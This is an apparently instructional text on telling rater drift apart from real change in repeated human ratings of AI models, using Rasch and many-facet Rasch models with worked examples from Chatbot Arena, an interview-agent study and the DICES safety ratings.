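# Separating rater drift from value change in repeated evaluations of AI models

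## What can change when an AI model is rated repeatedly

In a repeated evaluation of an AI model, people score the model's answers over several rounds against the same written criteria. Developers use the scores to see whether a new version is more honest or less harmful than the last, and buyers use them to choose between models. A score depends on the rater as well as the answer, so the average can fall because the raters have become harsher or because harsher raters have joined. Developers and buyers still tend to attribute a fall to the model. Essay examiners have had this problem for more than a century, and most of the statistical methods for dealing with it come from educational testing.

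In a simple repeated evaluation, the organiser fixes a list of prompts, such as 200 questions designed to elicit false statements. The current version of the model answers them all, and a panel of raters scores each answer using a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. Six months later, the next version answers the same prompts, and a panel with some of the same members scores the new answers using the same rubric.

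*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints a rubric that 15 raters used to score machine-written news summaries for OpenAI. On its seven-point scale for accuracy, a summary earns 7 if it contains no incorrect statements or misleading implications, and at most 5 if it adds anything that the article does not mention. The scale for coherence is looser. A score of 4 means that mistakes or confusing phrasing make the summary "a bit hard to understand". Each rater decides how much difficulty counts as "a bit", and nothing in the rubric keeps that judgment consistent between rounds.

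### Four sources of a changed average

The average score can differ between two rounds because the model's answers changed, raters who took part in both rounds became more or less severe, the panel's composition changed, or the prompts changed. Panel composition means who is on the panel and what share of the ratings each person gives.

The evaluator wants to detect changes in the model's answers, which can happen without any announcement. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March, although users saw the same product name throughout.

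Chen and colleagues' own study is about raters who became harsher on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of frozen models, meaning dated versions that vendors offer as fixed and models whose published weights do not change. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Because a change in who was voting could have caused this rise, they also followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within the same identifier, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. However, an identifier stands for a network address, which several people may share, and the votes do not show whether people became harder to satisfy because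 they demanded more of an answer or because they noticed more of its faults.

Raters may also become more lenient, though the evidence for this is weaker. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers each rate one unchanged research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The second rating averaged 0.44 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so chance could account for the whole difference. The researchers also rated a set of AI-generated ideas each time. The later set seemed better, but the gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the shift on the unchanged idea.

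A change in who does the rating can shift the average score even when no rater's standard changes. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Reviewers at the firm had scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a rubric with nine families of criteria. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a second joined, whose scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. The second reviewer scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the batch of 10 August, which lowered that batch's average by about 0.34 standard deviations (0.43 × 0.79). Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's score rose by 0.48 after adjustment for who was scoring, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

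A fixed list keeps the prompts constant, but evaluations of deployed systems often lack one because users supply the tasks. In the job interviews, the share of software and engineering roles rose from 17% in March to 27% in May. Over roughly the same weeks, the rate of critical failures, such as sound and picture being badly out of sync, rose from 2.8% to a peak of 6.3%. Zhang and Esposito think the new mix of roles may have caused part of that rise. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, the effect looks small. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length lowered the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. However, that adjustment relies on labels because the public log contains no prompt text.

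### Latent score, severity and logits

Statistical models separate these influences by estimating a number for each. The latent score, θ, is the level of the rated quality, such as honesty, inferred for an answer or a whole AI model after adjusting for raters and prompts. Severity, ρ, is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give the same answers. Rater drift is a change over time in how the same rater scores answers of the same quality. The simplest example is a rise in that rater's ρ.

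Both numbers are in logits. Suppose raters judge each answer as either acceptable or not acceptable. If they accept an answer with probability P, the odds of acceptance are P/(1 − P), and the logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. An acceptance rate of 73.1% gives odds of 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1.0. A rate of 50% gives odds of 1, or 0 logits, and lower rates give negative logits.

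The simplest model in this unit dates from 1960 and bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, set it out for school tests, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. In logits, with δ for the difficulty, this becomes

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-\delta .$$

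In an AI evaluation, the answer replaces the pupil, and a rater's acceptance replaces a correct response. If every answer responds to the same prompt, the rater can replace the test question, and the right-hand side becomes θ − ρ, where ρ is the rater's severity. The many-facet Rasch model, a later extension, subtracts both difficulty and severity and can handle scales with more than two categories.

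Suppose an answer has a latent score of 1 logit and a rater has a severity of 0. The rater accepts answers of that quality 73.1% of the time. If the rater's severity rises by 1 logit, acceptance falls to 50%, a drop of 23 percentage points. For a better answer, with a latent score of 3, the same rise lowers acceptance from 95.3% to 88.1%, a drop of only 7 points. The raw averages of two AI models rated by the same drifting panel can therefore fall by quite different amounts even though neither model has changed, which is a good reason to compare them in logits.

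The formula depends only on the difference between θ and ρ. Adding the same amount to every latent score and every severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies.

### Other rater effects

Severity is reputed to be the most pervasive and most harmful rater effect (Eckes, 2017, *Rater effects*), but raters differ in other ways too. Centrality is a habit of scoring near the middle of the scale, as when a rater uses only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. Halo occurs when one general impression affects scores on criteria that should be judged separately, so that a fluent answer also gets a high mark for accuracy. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* describes inconsistency in clinical examinations as a failure to keep to the same criteria across examinees and over time. Differential rater functioning is severity that depends on what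 the rater is judging. For example, the stricter reviewer of the interview agent scored its response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than his colleague did, but the two agreed about whether the video had frozen.

The same terms apply to AI systems that act as raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to hate-speech ratings from nine large language models and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the rating scale.

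### Agreement and stability

Evaluators commonly check a panel by having two raters score the same answers and measuring how often they agree. This measures agreement within a single round, so it can miss drift between rounds. Suppose two raters both score four answers 4, 3, 3 and 2 in March, then both score the same answers 3, 2, 2 and 1 in September. They agree perfectly in each round, but the average score has dropped by a full point.

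Whole panels can shift in this way when something affects all the raters at once. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found higher standards even among first-time voters on Chatbot Arena. For each month later that these voters arrived, their share of "both are bad" votes on the same frozen pairs rose by 1.25 points. The researchers attribute this to people having grown used to better AI before they came to the site, but the data cannot rule out that later arrivals were also different kinds of people.

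Comparing raters with one another does not reveal a shift they share. The two reviewers of the interview agent both scored nine of the same batches, and the stricter one scored lower in all nine, by between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations. This is decent evidence that neither reviewer moved far relative to the other, but both could have drifted together. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that such a drift would look exactly like a change in the agent, and they had to assume that none occurred.

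Poor agreement among raters does not show that they have drifted. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement among the raters of news summaries with weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the four criteria, but raters who disagree that much may each still be applying a consistent standard of their own.

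Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, pointed out that biases in the procedure can distort measures of agreement between raters, and Eckes notes that high agreement can go together with low accuracy. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), agreement statistics cannot establish how much inaccuracy a set of scores contains, or of what type. Large testing programmes therefore assess stability over time separately. To measure agreement within a year, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, has a second scorer repeat 5% of the scoring in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. To measure consistency between years, it uses trend scoring, in which current scorers rescore responses from an earlier year. NCES, the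 government statistics agency responsible for the programme, reports the two kinds of reliability side by side.

### From essay marking to AI evaluation

The literature that Eckes reviews goes back to Francis Edgeworth's 1890 paper on the element of chance in competitive examinations. More recent work covers essays, speaking tests for foreign students and clinical examinations in medicine, where an examiner has to judge a performance because there is no single correct answer. Standard many-facet models assume that each rater's severity stays constant during scoring. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, observes that this assumption often fails in practice, especially when raters score many examinees over several hours or days. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that a change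 in scoring between two occasions can bias the estimated change in results, which is a serious problem for testing programmes that report trends.

Drift in professional scoring can still be slight. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a 2019 study in which essay scorers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's score was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

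AI evaluations may not be as steady. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe testing companies as using very large pools of trained raters, many of whom make a career of scoring. AI developers often hire annotators from crowdsourcing sites or bring in specialists for temporary projects. A few unusual raters affect the results more in a small pool, and fewer people remain to score in two successive rounds when the staff are temporary.

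In other respects, repeated evaluation is easier with AI models than with pupils. The evaluator can store a model's exact answer and show it to a later panel, whereas an oral examination can be rated again only if somebody recorded it. A frozen model can also answer new prompts a year later without having changed, but a pupil will have learned or forgotten something by then. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend keeping frozen models in an evaluation as fixed reference points. They consider stored pairs of prompt and answer even stricter reference points, because these also hold the task constant.

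Freezing a model requires control over how it runs. Zhang and Esposito caution that a vendor can update what it serves without changing the version name. Even if the weights stay the same, an operator can change a model's answers by giving it a new system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

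## Why a change in scores does not show what changed

Suppose a developer has people rate an AI model's honesty in March and again in September. In March, version 1 of the model answers 200 prompts. Ten raters split the answers so that two judge each one as acceptable or not acceptable, for 400 ratings in total. In September, version 2 answers the same prompts, and the same ten raters judge its answers using the same rubric, each doing the same share of the work. The acceptance rate falls from 73.1% to 62.0%.

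In logits, the acceptance rate fell from 1.00 to 0.49, a drop of 0.51. For n independent ratings with acceptance rate P, the standard error of the logit is 1/√(nP(1 − P)), which is 0.113 in March and 0.103 in September. The standard error of the difference is √(0.113² + 0.103²), or about 0.15, so the drop is more than three times its standard error. Two ratings of the same answer tend to agree, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger, but the standard error would be only 0.22 even if the second rating always matched the first.

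Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The prompts and the panel's composition did not change, so the remaining possible explanations are changes in the model's answers and changes in the raters' standards.

### Two explanations with the same predictions

One explanation is that version 2 is less honest. Perhaps the developer trained it to give fuller answers, and it now fills gaps in its knowledge with invented details. The raters still apply the March standard and reject more answers because more contain false statements.

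The other explanation is that version 2 is just as honest as version 1, but the raters have become harsher. After six months of practice, they notice small overstatements they would have missed in March, or they penalize faults they used to excuse.

To write both explanations in the same terms, let θ depend on the model and the round, δ on the prompt, and ρ on the rater and the round:

$$\log\frac{P_{mirt}}{1-P_{mirt}}=\theta_{mt}-\delta_i-\rho_{rt}.$$

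Here m is the model version, i the prompt, r the rater and t the round. Now add any number c to every latent score and every severity in round 2:

$$(\theta_{m2}+c)-\delta_i-(\rho_{r2}+c)=\theta_{m2}-\delta_i-\rho_{r2}.$$

The c cancels, so the predicted probability of acceptance does not change for any model, prompt or rater. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed ratings under the statistical model, also stays the same. No statistical test on these ratings can therefore favour one value of c over another.

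For simple arithmetic, suppose that every prompt has a difficulty of 0 and that all ten raters had a severity of 0 in March. Version 1 then has a latent score of 1.00. All of the following accounts of September fit equally well:

| Account of September | θ | ρ | θ − ρ | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model less honest, panel unchanged | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 62.0% |
| Model unchanged, panel harsher | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 62.0% |
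| Model slightly less honest, panel slightly harsher | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 62.0% |
| Model more honest, panel much harsher | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 62.0% |

The last row shows that we cannot determine from the ratings even whether the model got better or worse. Statisticians call θ and ρ "not identified" because different pairs of values predict exactly the same data. Collecting 40,000 ratings per round would cut the standard error from 0.15 to 0.015, but would only give a more precise estimate of θ − ρ.

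If the September evaluation had used new prompts, the scores could also have changed because those prompts were harder, and the analyst could have added a second arbitrary constant to their difficulties. Reusing the same 200 prompts removes that constant, provided that their difficulty has not changed. It does not remove c, which appears only in θ and ρ.

Reusing the raters does not help either if their standards may have changed. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, follows earlier work in requiring that two tests partly share at least two of three things: examinees, tasks and raters. The running example easily meets this requirement because both evaluations use the same prompts and raters. However, Uto's method fixes the severity of the common raters at the values estimated from the earlier test, and the simulations that tested it gave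 those raters exactly the same severity both times. The results therefore apply to raters who do not drift, whereas the raters in the running example may have drifted.

To determine c, the evaluator needs a θ or ρ that is known to be unchanged. Suppose the September panel also rates a frozen model, F, whose θ must be the same in both rounds. Adding a nonzero c to F's latent score in round 2 alone would make the two values differ, so c must be 0. Stored answers from March can serve the same purpose, as can a rater whose standard is known to have stayed the same.

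Classroom observation scores have the same ambiguity. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) examines two years of scores for 458 middle-school teachers. Both lesson quality and rater behaviour could have changed during that time.

### How software hides the choice

A program needs a fixed zero point to produce a single set of estimates. Uto's version of the many-facet Rasch model sets the first rater's severity to zero. Other common choices are to set the average severity or the average latent score to zero.

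Within one round, this choice is harmless. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) explains that a constraint cannot be false if it only sets the zero point. But if an analyst fits the model separately in each round and compares the results, the second constraint amounts to a claim about what stayed the same.

If the analyst sets mean severity to zero in both March and September, the model's estimated latent score falls from 1.00 to 0.49, while the panel's average severity stays at zero because of the constraint. If the analyst instead sets the mean latent score to zero in both rounds, the model's score stays at 0 and the panel's average severity rises from −1.00 to −0.49. Both analyses fit the ratings equally well, although the whole 0.51 appears as a change in the model in one and in the panel in the other. An analyst who accepts the program's default constraint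 has chosen between these two explanations, perhaps without knowing it.

Winsteps' *Nested facet designs*, a page from the manual of the Rasch program Facets, explains this choice using a test with seven prompts, of which each candidate answers only one. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be more able or she may have had an easier prompt. The analyst can set the average ability of each prompt's candidates to zero, which attributes all the differences between the groups to the difficulty of the prompts, or give every prompt the same difficulty, which attributes those differences to the candidates' ability.

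Assuming equal average ability is sensible if the organisers assigned the prompts at random, but not if the candidates chose their own. Weaker candidates may prefer "My day at the zoo" and stronger ones "Einstein's theory of relativity". When candidates choose, the manual advises using information from outside the data, for example by asking experts to match pieces of work of equal quality across the prompts.

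Identification can also fail when two terms in the model describe the same thing. If a model has one term for each student and another for the student's gender, the analysis cannot separate John's individual ability from the effect of being male. AI evaluations are prone to this problem because each answer comes from only one system. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to add a term for the summarising system to their analysis of news summaries, identification problems prevented them from estimating the model, so they fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems. Each model has its own zero point, so a ranking of the systems by average latent score depends partly on how the software set those zero points.

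### Disconnected data

Data are connected when a chain of shared ratings joins every rater and every answer to all the others. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection* shows what happens when the chain breaks. Four judges rated the creativity of seven junior scientists on five criteria, using a scale with a maximum of 9. Averaged over the criteria, the ratings were:

| Judge | Anne | Betty | Chris | David | Edward | Fred | George |
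|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avogadro | 4.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Brahe | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Cavendish | – | – | – | 3.0 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Davey | – | – | – | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Betty has the highest average, 6.3, but her judges may have been lenient. The three scientists on the left average 4.97 and the four on the right average 4.53. This difference could arise because the scientists on the left are more creative or because their judges, Avogadro and Brahe, are more lenient. Comparisons within a block do not have this problem. For example, both of Betty's judges rated her above Anne.

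Facets warns that these data may contain two disjoint subsets, but it still prints a measure for everyone. In the example output in Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, student 1 has a measure of 0.09 logits, student 2 has −2.25 and student 11 has −0.45. Students 1 and 2 belong to the same subset, so the gap of 2.34 between them is meaningful. The gap of 0.54 between students 1 and 11 is arbitrary, because student 11 belongs to another subset and every measure in one subset could be raised by the same amount without changing the fit statistics or standard errors. Those statistics therefore can't be used to detect the problem. The manual recommends trying both remedies, first treating the tasks as alike and then the people.

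The honesty ratings are disconnected too, even though the same raters took part in both rounds. If severity can change, each rater needs separate severity values for March and September, as if the panel had 20 members, ten who scored only version 1 in March and ten who scored only version 2 in September. The common prompts appear in both blocks but do not connect them. The manual describes a similar case in which two judges used the same three items and both scored every second person, but four people performed task X and four others performed task Y. The scores on task X were lower, either because the task was harder or the people were less able.

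If an analyst enters each rater only once, the program assumes that the rater's severity was the same in both rounds. This assumption connects the data, so the program gives no warning and attributes the whole drop of 0.51 to the model. The lack of a warning therefore does not show that the raters were stable.

### Only relative changes are detectable

Ratings from two rounds can still show whether some raters moved relative to others. Suppose the AI model stays the same and rater 1 becomes 1 logit harsher while the other nine do not change. The analyst can see that the gap between rater 1 and the others has grown by 1 logit. But if the software sets rater 1's severity to zero in both rounds, it will report that the other nine became 1 logit more lenient and the model became 1 logit worse, an explanation that gives the ratings the same likelihood as the true one.

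Bechger and colleagues make this argument about differential item functioning, which occurs when a test question is harder for one group of people than for another group of equal ability. They write the Rasch model for two groups and show that adding one constant to all the abilities and difficulties in the first group, and a different constant to all those in the second, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences in difficulty between questions within each group. We can tell that a question has become harder for one group relative to other questions, but if every question becomes harder by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the group's ability had fallen.

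In their invented example, pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school answer the same three arithmetic questions. Questions 2 and 3 differ in difficulty by the same amount in both groups. Question 1, a plain subtraction, is 0.5 logits easier than question 2 for the primary pupils but 1 logit harder for the secondary pupils.

One analyst might use questions 2 and 3 as anchors, because they form the larger stable set, and conclude that question 1 changed. Another might anchor on question 1, because curriculum experts say that both groups should find subtraction easy and that questions 2 and 3 depend on skills that some primary pupils lack. Both analyses fit the data equally well. But with the same pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass in the first analysis and only about 10% in the second.

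Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, accordingly test pairs of questions instead of single ones. Rewritten for raters r and s, their statistic is

$$D_{rs}=\frac{(\hat\rho_{r2}-\hat\rho_{s2})-(\hat\rho_{r1}-\hat\rho_{s1})}{\text{standard error of the numerator}},$$

where the hats denote estimates. If the gap between the two raters has not changed, D follows roughly a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond about ±2 suggests that it has. The constant c cancels within each bracket, and the result does not depend on where the software sets zero. Any shift that the raters share cancels as well. If all ten raters became 0.51 logits harsher, the expected value of D would be zero for every pair.

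Checking how well the model fits the data does not reveal a shared shift either. *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests* (Humphry and Montuoro, 2021) explains why a test can favour one group on every question without this check detecting it. The usual estimation method chooses each person's ability so that the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. If every question favours boys, their estimated abilities rise until the two totals match. In the honesty evaluation, setting θ to 0.49 and ρ to 0 gives an expected 248 acceptances out of 400, which is the number the panel gave, so the fit gives no sign that the panel became harsher.

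Humphry and Montuoro demonstrated this with 806 boys and 798 girls who took a reasoning test in Australian secondary schools. When they analysed the nonverbal questions alone, the boys' average ability was 0.255 logits higher than the girls', and the questions seemed balanced, with 16 favouring boys and 17 favouring girls. When they estimated ability from the nonverbal and verbal questions together, 22 of the nonverbal questions favoured boys and 12 favoured girls, while 6 of the verbal questions favoured boys and 23 favoured girls.

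Adding verbal questions revealed a difference that the nonverbal questions alone had hidden. But the difference is still relative, because saying that the nonverbal questions favour boys compared with the verbal ones is the same as saying that the verbal questions favour girls compared with the nonverbal ones. In an AI evaluation, extra material can show what changed only if the evaluator has good reason to believe that material stayed the same.

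### Whether most raters can be assumed stable

Analysts often assume that most candidate anchors are stable, so they use the largest group whose members have kept their positions relative to one another. Bechger and Maris regard this assumption as an opinion that no data can prove or disprove. They credit Norman Verhelst with pointing out that, under this assumption, the same question can count as changed in a test where it belongs to the minority and as stable in another where questions like it form the majority.

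There may not even be a majority of questions whose difficulty relative to one another stays the same. Bechger and colleagues compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took a 15-question section of an IQ test on a computer with 572 who took it on paper. The questions looked the same in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed. They seemed to fall into three groups of seven, five and three questions, and within each group relative difficulty was about the same in both formats. The largest group contained fewer than half of the questions, though the boundaries are uncertain because the researchers found the groups by inspecting the results.

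For raters, the assumption is reasonable when the likely causes of drift affect individuals separately. One rater may get tired and another may misremember the rubric, but eight raters are unlikely to drift by the same amount for separate reasons. If eight of ten raters still differ from one another by the same amounts as before, the simplest explanation is that those eight have not drifted.

The assumption becomes merely convenient when something could have affected most of the panel at once. Suppose nine of ten raters attend a training session that makes each of them 0.51 logits harsher. The nine keep their relative positions, so the majority rule treats them as stable. It then implies that the tenth rater became 0.51 logits more lenient and that the AI model became 0.51 logits worse, although neither changed. Most raters could also become harsher as they get used to better AI, as may have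 happened among the voters on Chatbot Arena.

Bechger and colleagues ask anyone who uses such a rule to state it, so that readers can decide whether they agree with it. If all ten raters in the honesty evaluation kept their relative positions, an analyst using the rule would treat the whole panel as stable and attribute the drop to version 2. But the ratings would look the same if all ten had become harsher by the same amount.

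## Estimating rater severity with the many-facet Rasch model

Most rubrics offer more than two scores. In his 1989 doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, John Michael Linacre extended Rasch's model to raters who choose among several ordered categories. With θ for the latent score and ρ for severity, his model is

$$\log\frac{P_{nirk}}{P_{nir(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_r-\tau_k .$$

Here Pₙᵢᵣₖ is the probability that rater r gives answer n a score of k on criterion i. The left-hand side is the log odds of that score against the score just below it. The odds rise with the answer's latent score, θ, and fall with the criterion's difficulty, δ, and the rater's severity, ρ.

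The last term, τ, is the threshold between two neighbouring scores. If the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty are both zero, an answer whose latent score equals τ for the step from 2 to 3 is as likely to get a 2 as a 3. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so moving from 1 to 2 may take a different amount of improvement than moving from 3 to 4. A scale with two categories has only one threshold, which analysts set to zero, so the formula reduces to the one for accepting or rejecting an answer.

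To get the probability of each score on a scale from 1 to K, add up the steps needed to reach it, take the exponential, and divide by the total for all scores:

$$P_{nirk}=\frac{\exp\sum_{s=2}^{k}(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_r-\tau_s)}{\sum_{h=1}^{K}\exp\sum_{s=2}^{h}(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_r-\tau_s)} .$$

For the lowest score there are no steps to add, so its sum is 0.

### One answer and two raters

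Suppose a severe rater (ρ = 1) scores an answer on a four-point scale. The answer has a latent score of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The three steps are then 1 − 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The running totals for scores 1 to 4 are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and their exponentials are 1, 4.48, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 10.96. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives a 9.1% chance of a 1 and a 40.9% chance of a 2.

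For a mild rater with ρ = −1, the steps are 3.5, 2 and 0.5, and the running totals are 0, 3.5, 5.5 and 6. The table also includes a rater of average severity.

| Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (ρ = −1) | 0.1% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59.1% | 3.54 |
| Average (ρ = 0) | 1.5% | 18.4% | 49.9% | 30.3% | 3.09 |
| Severe (ρ = 1) | 9.1% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 9.1% | 2.50 |

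The same answer will most likely get a 4 from the mild rater and a 2 or a 3 from the severe one. A gap of 2 logits between raters is not extreme. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) analyses 18 raters who scored essays for TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits despite extensive training.

### How overlap separates severity from quality

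If two raters score the same answer on the same criterion, the difference between their log odds is

$$(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_1-\tau_k)-(\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_2-\tau_k)=\rho_2-\rho_1 .$$

When two raters score the same answers, the quality of those answers cancels out of the comparison between the raters. The analyst can therefore estimate how much harsher one rater is than the other, and then adjust for that difference when comparing answers that only one of them scored.

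When a chain of shared answers connects two raters, the difference in their severity is the sum of the differences along the chain. Longer chains give less precise estimates. If two differences each have a standard error of 0.20 and their errors are independent, their sum has a standard error of 0.28.

*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) showed that rater severity can be estimated with little overlap between judges. It analysed an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks, with only one judge scoring each performance. The organisers divided the tasks into three groups of five, gave each group to a different judge, and varied the combination of judges from candidate to candidate. Three judges therefore scored each candidate, which linked those judges to one another, and every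 judge scored all 15 tasks at some point.

This design assumes that one ability underlies all of a candidate's performances. An AI evaluator could copy it by having different raters score different criteria for the same answer, but this assumes that one latent score underlies all the criteria. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having three to five raters score each answer while keeping the data connected.

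The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51. After adjustment for severity, a candidate who scored 25 out of 45 had an estimated ability of 0.43, about the same as the 0.41 of a candidate who scored 33. Another candidate who also scored 25, but had milder judges, had an estimated ability of −0.19. These estimates are still imprecise because each rests on only 15 ratings. The estimates for the two candidates who scored 25 each had a standard error of 0.27, so the gap of 0.62 between them was only 1.62 times its own standard error.

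### Estimation

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, δ, ρ and τ that make the observed ratings most probable. In Rasch models, the predicted total score then equals the actual total for every answer, criterion and rater, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* explains. Suppose a rater's scores add up to 50, but the current estimates predict 56. The program raises that rater's severity, recalculates all the other estimates, and repeats until the totals match.

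The TestDaF analysis fixes the zero point by setting the average rater severity, the average criterion difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero, while leaving the examinees' average free. An examinee with a latent score of 0 is then level with the average rater and criterion.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for an answer that gets the top score from every rater, because the predicted total approaches the maximum as the estimate rises but never reaches it. Such perfect scores are common in AI evaluations. Bayesian estimation avoids the problem by combining the ratings with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. The prior keeps extreme estimates finite by pulling them towards its middle, most strongly for answers with few ratings.

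### Fit, reliability and adjusted averages

A severe rater may still be predictable. To check this, analysts compare each rating, x, with the score that the model expects, e, and divide by the standard deviation that the model predicts:

$$z_{nir}=\frac{x_{nir}-e_{nir}}{\sqrt{w_{nir}}},$$

where w is the predicted variance. In the worked example, the mild rater's expected score is 3.54 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so a score of 2 gives z = −2.59. The severe rater's expected score is 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.78, so the same score gives z = −0.64. Analysts commonly treat values beyond ±2 as unexpected, so a 2 is surprising from the mild rater and ordinary from the severe one.

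Two statistics summarise these values for each rater. Outfit is the average of z². Infit is an average of z² weighted by w, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd score on a very good or very bad answer. Both are near 1 when a rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts. Higher values suggest erratic scoring. Lower values mean that the scores vary less than predicted, as when a rater nearly always gives a 3. Analysts commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high.

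Separation reliability is the share of the variation in a set of estimates that is not due to estimation error. A value near 1 is desirable for answers, because it means the panel can tell better answers from worse ones. For raters, a value near 1 means that they really differ in severity.

A panel can be highly reliable without measuring the right thing. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 large language models for the same 1,600 news summaries. The language models distinguished the summaries more reliably than the humans did (reliability of 0.948 against 0.859), but the two sets of latent scores had a correlation of only 0.372, so the panels' standards only partly matched.

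Software can convert a latent score back to the original scale for readers unfamiliar with logits. Winsteps' *Fair average* defines this adjusted score as the one to expect when everything else is average, including the rater's severity. The answer in the worked example has a fair average of 3.09, whether a mild or a severe rater scored it.

Raters have fair averages too, and two of the TestDaF raters show why these are useful. Rater 14 gave an average score of 3.45 and Rater 10 gave 3.48, so they looked equally strict. But Rater 14's severity was 1.83 logits and Rater 10's was −1.02. Their average scores were close because Rater 14 had scored better essays. For essays of average quality, the model predicts fair averages of 3.15 for Rater 14 and 3.94 for Rater 10.

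A fair average does not correct for a shift in severity between rounds that the whole panel shares, because "average severity" normally means the average of the panel in that round.

### The DICES safety ratings

*Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applied the many-facet model to judgments of AI safety. The data came from DICES, a public dataset in which 123 raters judged 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it into unsafe replies. Niu and colleagues randomly selected five of the raters and 100 of the conversations. All five raters answered the same six questions about every selected conversation, so their ratings overlapped completely. The questions covered harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, policy breaches and overall safety.

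Rater severity ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. This gap of 2.49 logits multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories by about 12. Separation reliability for the raters was 0.99, and their separation index, which compares the spread of the estimates with their typical error, was 11.87. The index shows only that the raters' severities are very far apart relative to the error in estimating them. Niu and colleagues interpret it as at least ten distinct levels of severity, which is impossible with five raters.

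The word "severity" is misleading here. The raters recorded NO as 0, UNSURE as 1 and YES as 2, where YES meant that the conversation was harmful. A "severe" rater gives low scores, so the most severe of the five raters found the least harm. An evaluator who wants "severity" to mean strictness towards the chatbot can reverse the scores before fitting the model, so that higher scores mean safer conversations.

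Pairs of raters gave the same response between 28% and 63% of the time. Niu and colleagues found infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, which suggests that each rater applied a consistent standard but that the standards differed. They argue that these differences may reflect legitimate views about harm, in which case retraining the raters would lose information. The many-facet model cannot distinguish a legitimate view from an error. It adjusts every rating towards the average of the five raters selected, and another five might have had a different average.

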